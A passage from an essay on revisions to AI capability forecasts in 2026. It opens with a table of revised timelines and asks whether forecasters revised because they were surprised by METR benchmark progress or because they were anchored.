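| Metaculus: independent solution of a Millennium problem | August 2035 (August 2025) | December 2035 (June 2026) |
| Kokotajlo: Automated Coder | Late 2029 (start of 2026) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Kokotajlo: AI replaces all human researchers | Even chance before 2029 (August 2026) | During 2027 (November 2026) |
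| Patel: superintelligence | Most of a decade away or more (early 2026) | By 2030 (November 2026) |

### Surprise or anchoring?

Most of these revisions in 2026 were toward faster progress, but they are not independent, because several people responded to the same report in the same month. People who change their minds also have more reason to publish than people who don't. Mowshowitz (2026), who collected many of the November revisions in *Quickly, There's No Time*, notes that there are many skeptics. One skeptic, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates derived from METR's benchmark with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the benchmark estimates are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own figures. Someone who believes the companies' data has little reason to revise a date just because the benchmark improved.

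When progress accelerates, forecasts can be too low several times in a row even without anchoring. In early 2025, a forecaster who used the previous year's doubling time of 185 days would have expected METR's time horizon to grow 3.9 times in a year. At the 2025 doubling time of 135 days, it would grow 6.5 times. Using 135 days for 2026 would again have given too low a forecast, because the doubling time fell to about 3.6 months. The forecaster would have had to revise upward twice despite using the latest measured rate each time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, so such surprises should be most common in those fields.

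After enough such errors, a forecaster should allow for further acceleration, and someone who never does is giving the old rate too much weight. But the AI Futures Project allowed for acceleration early, and its scenario predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. For the forecasters who explained their revisions, surprise accounts for the size and timing of the changes better than anchoring does. Anchoring remains more plausible for LEAP's 3.4-hour forecast and for the revenue forecasts, where people saw a specific number just before they answered, but nobody tested this by showing a comparable group a different number.
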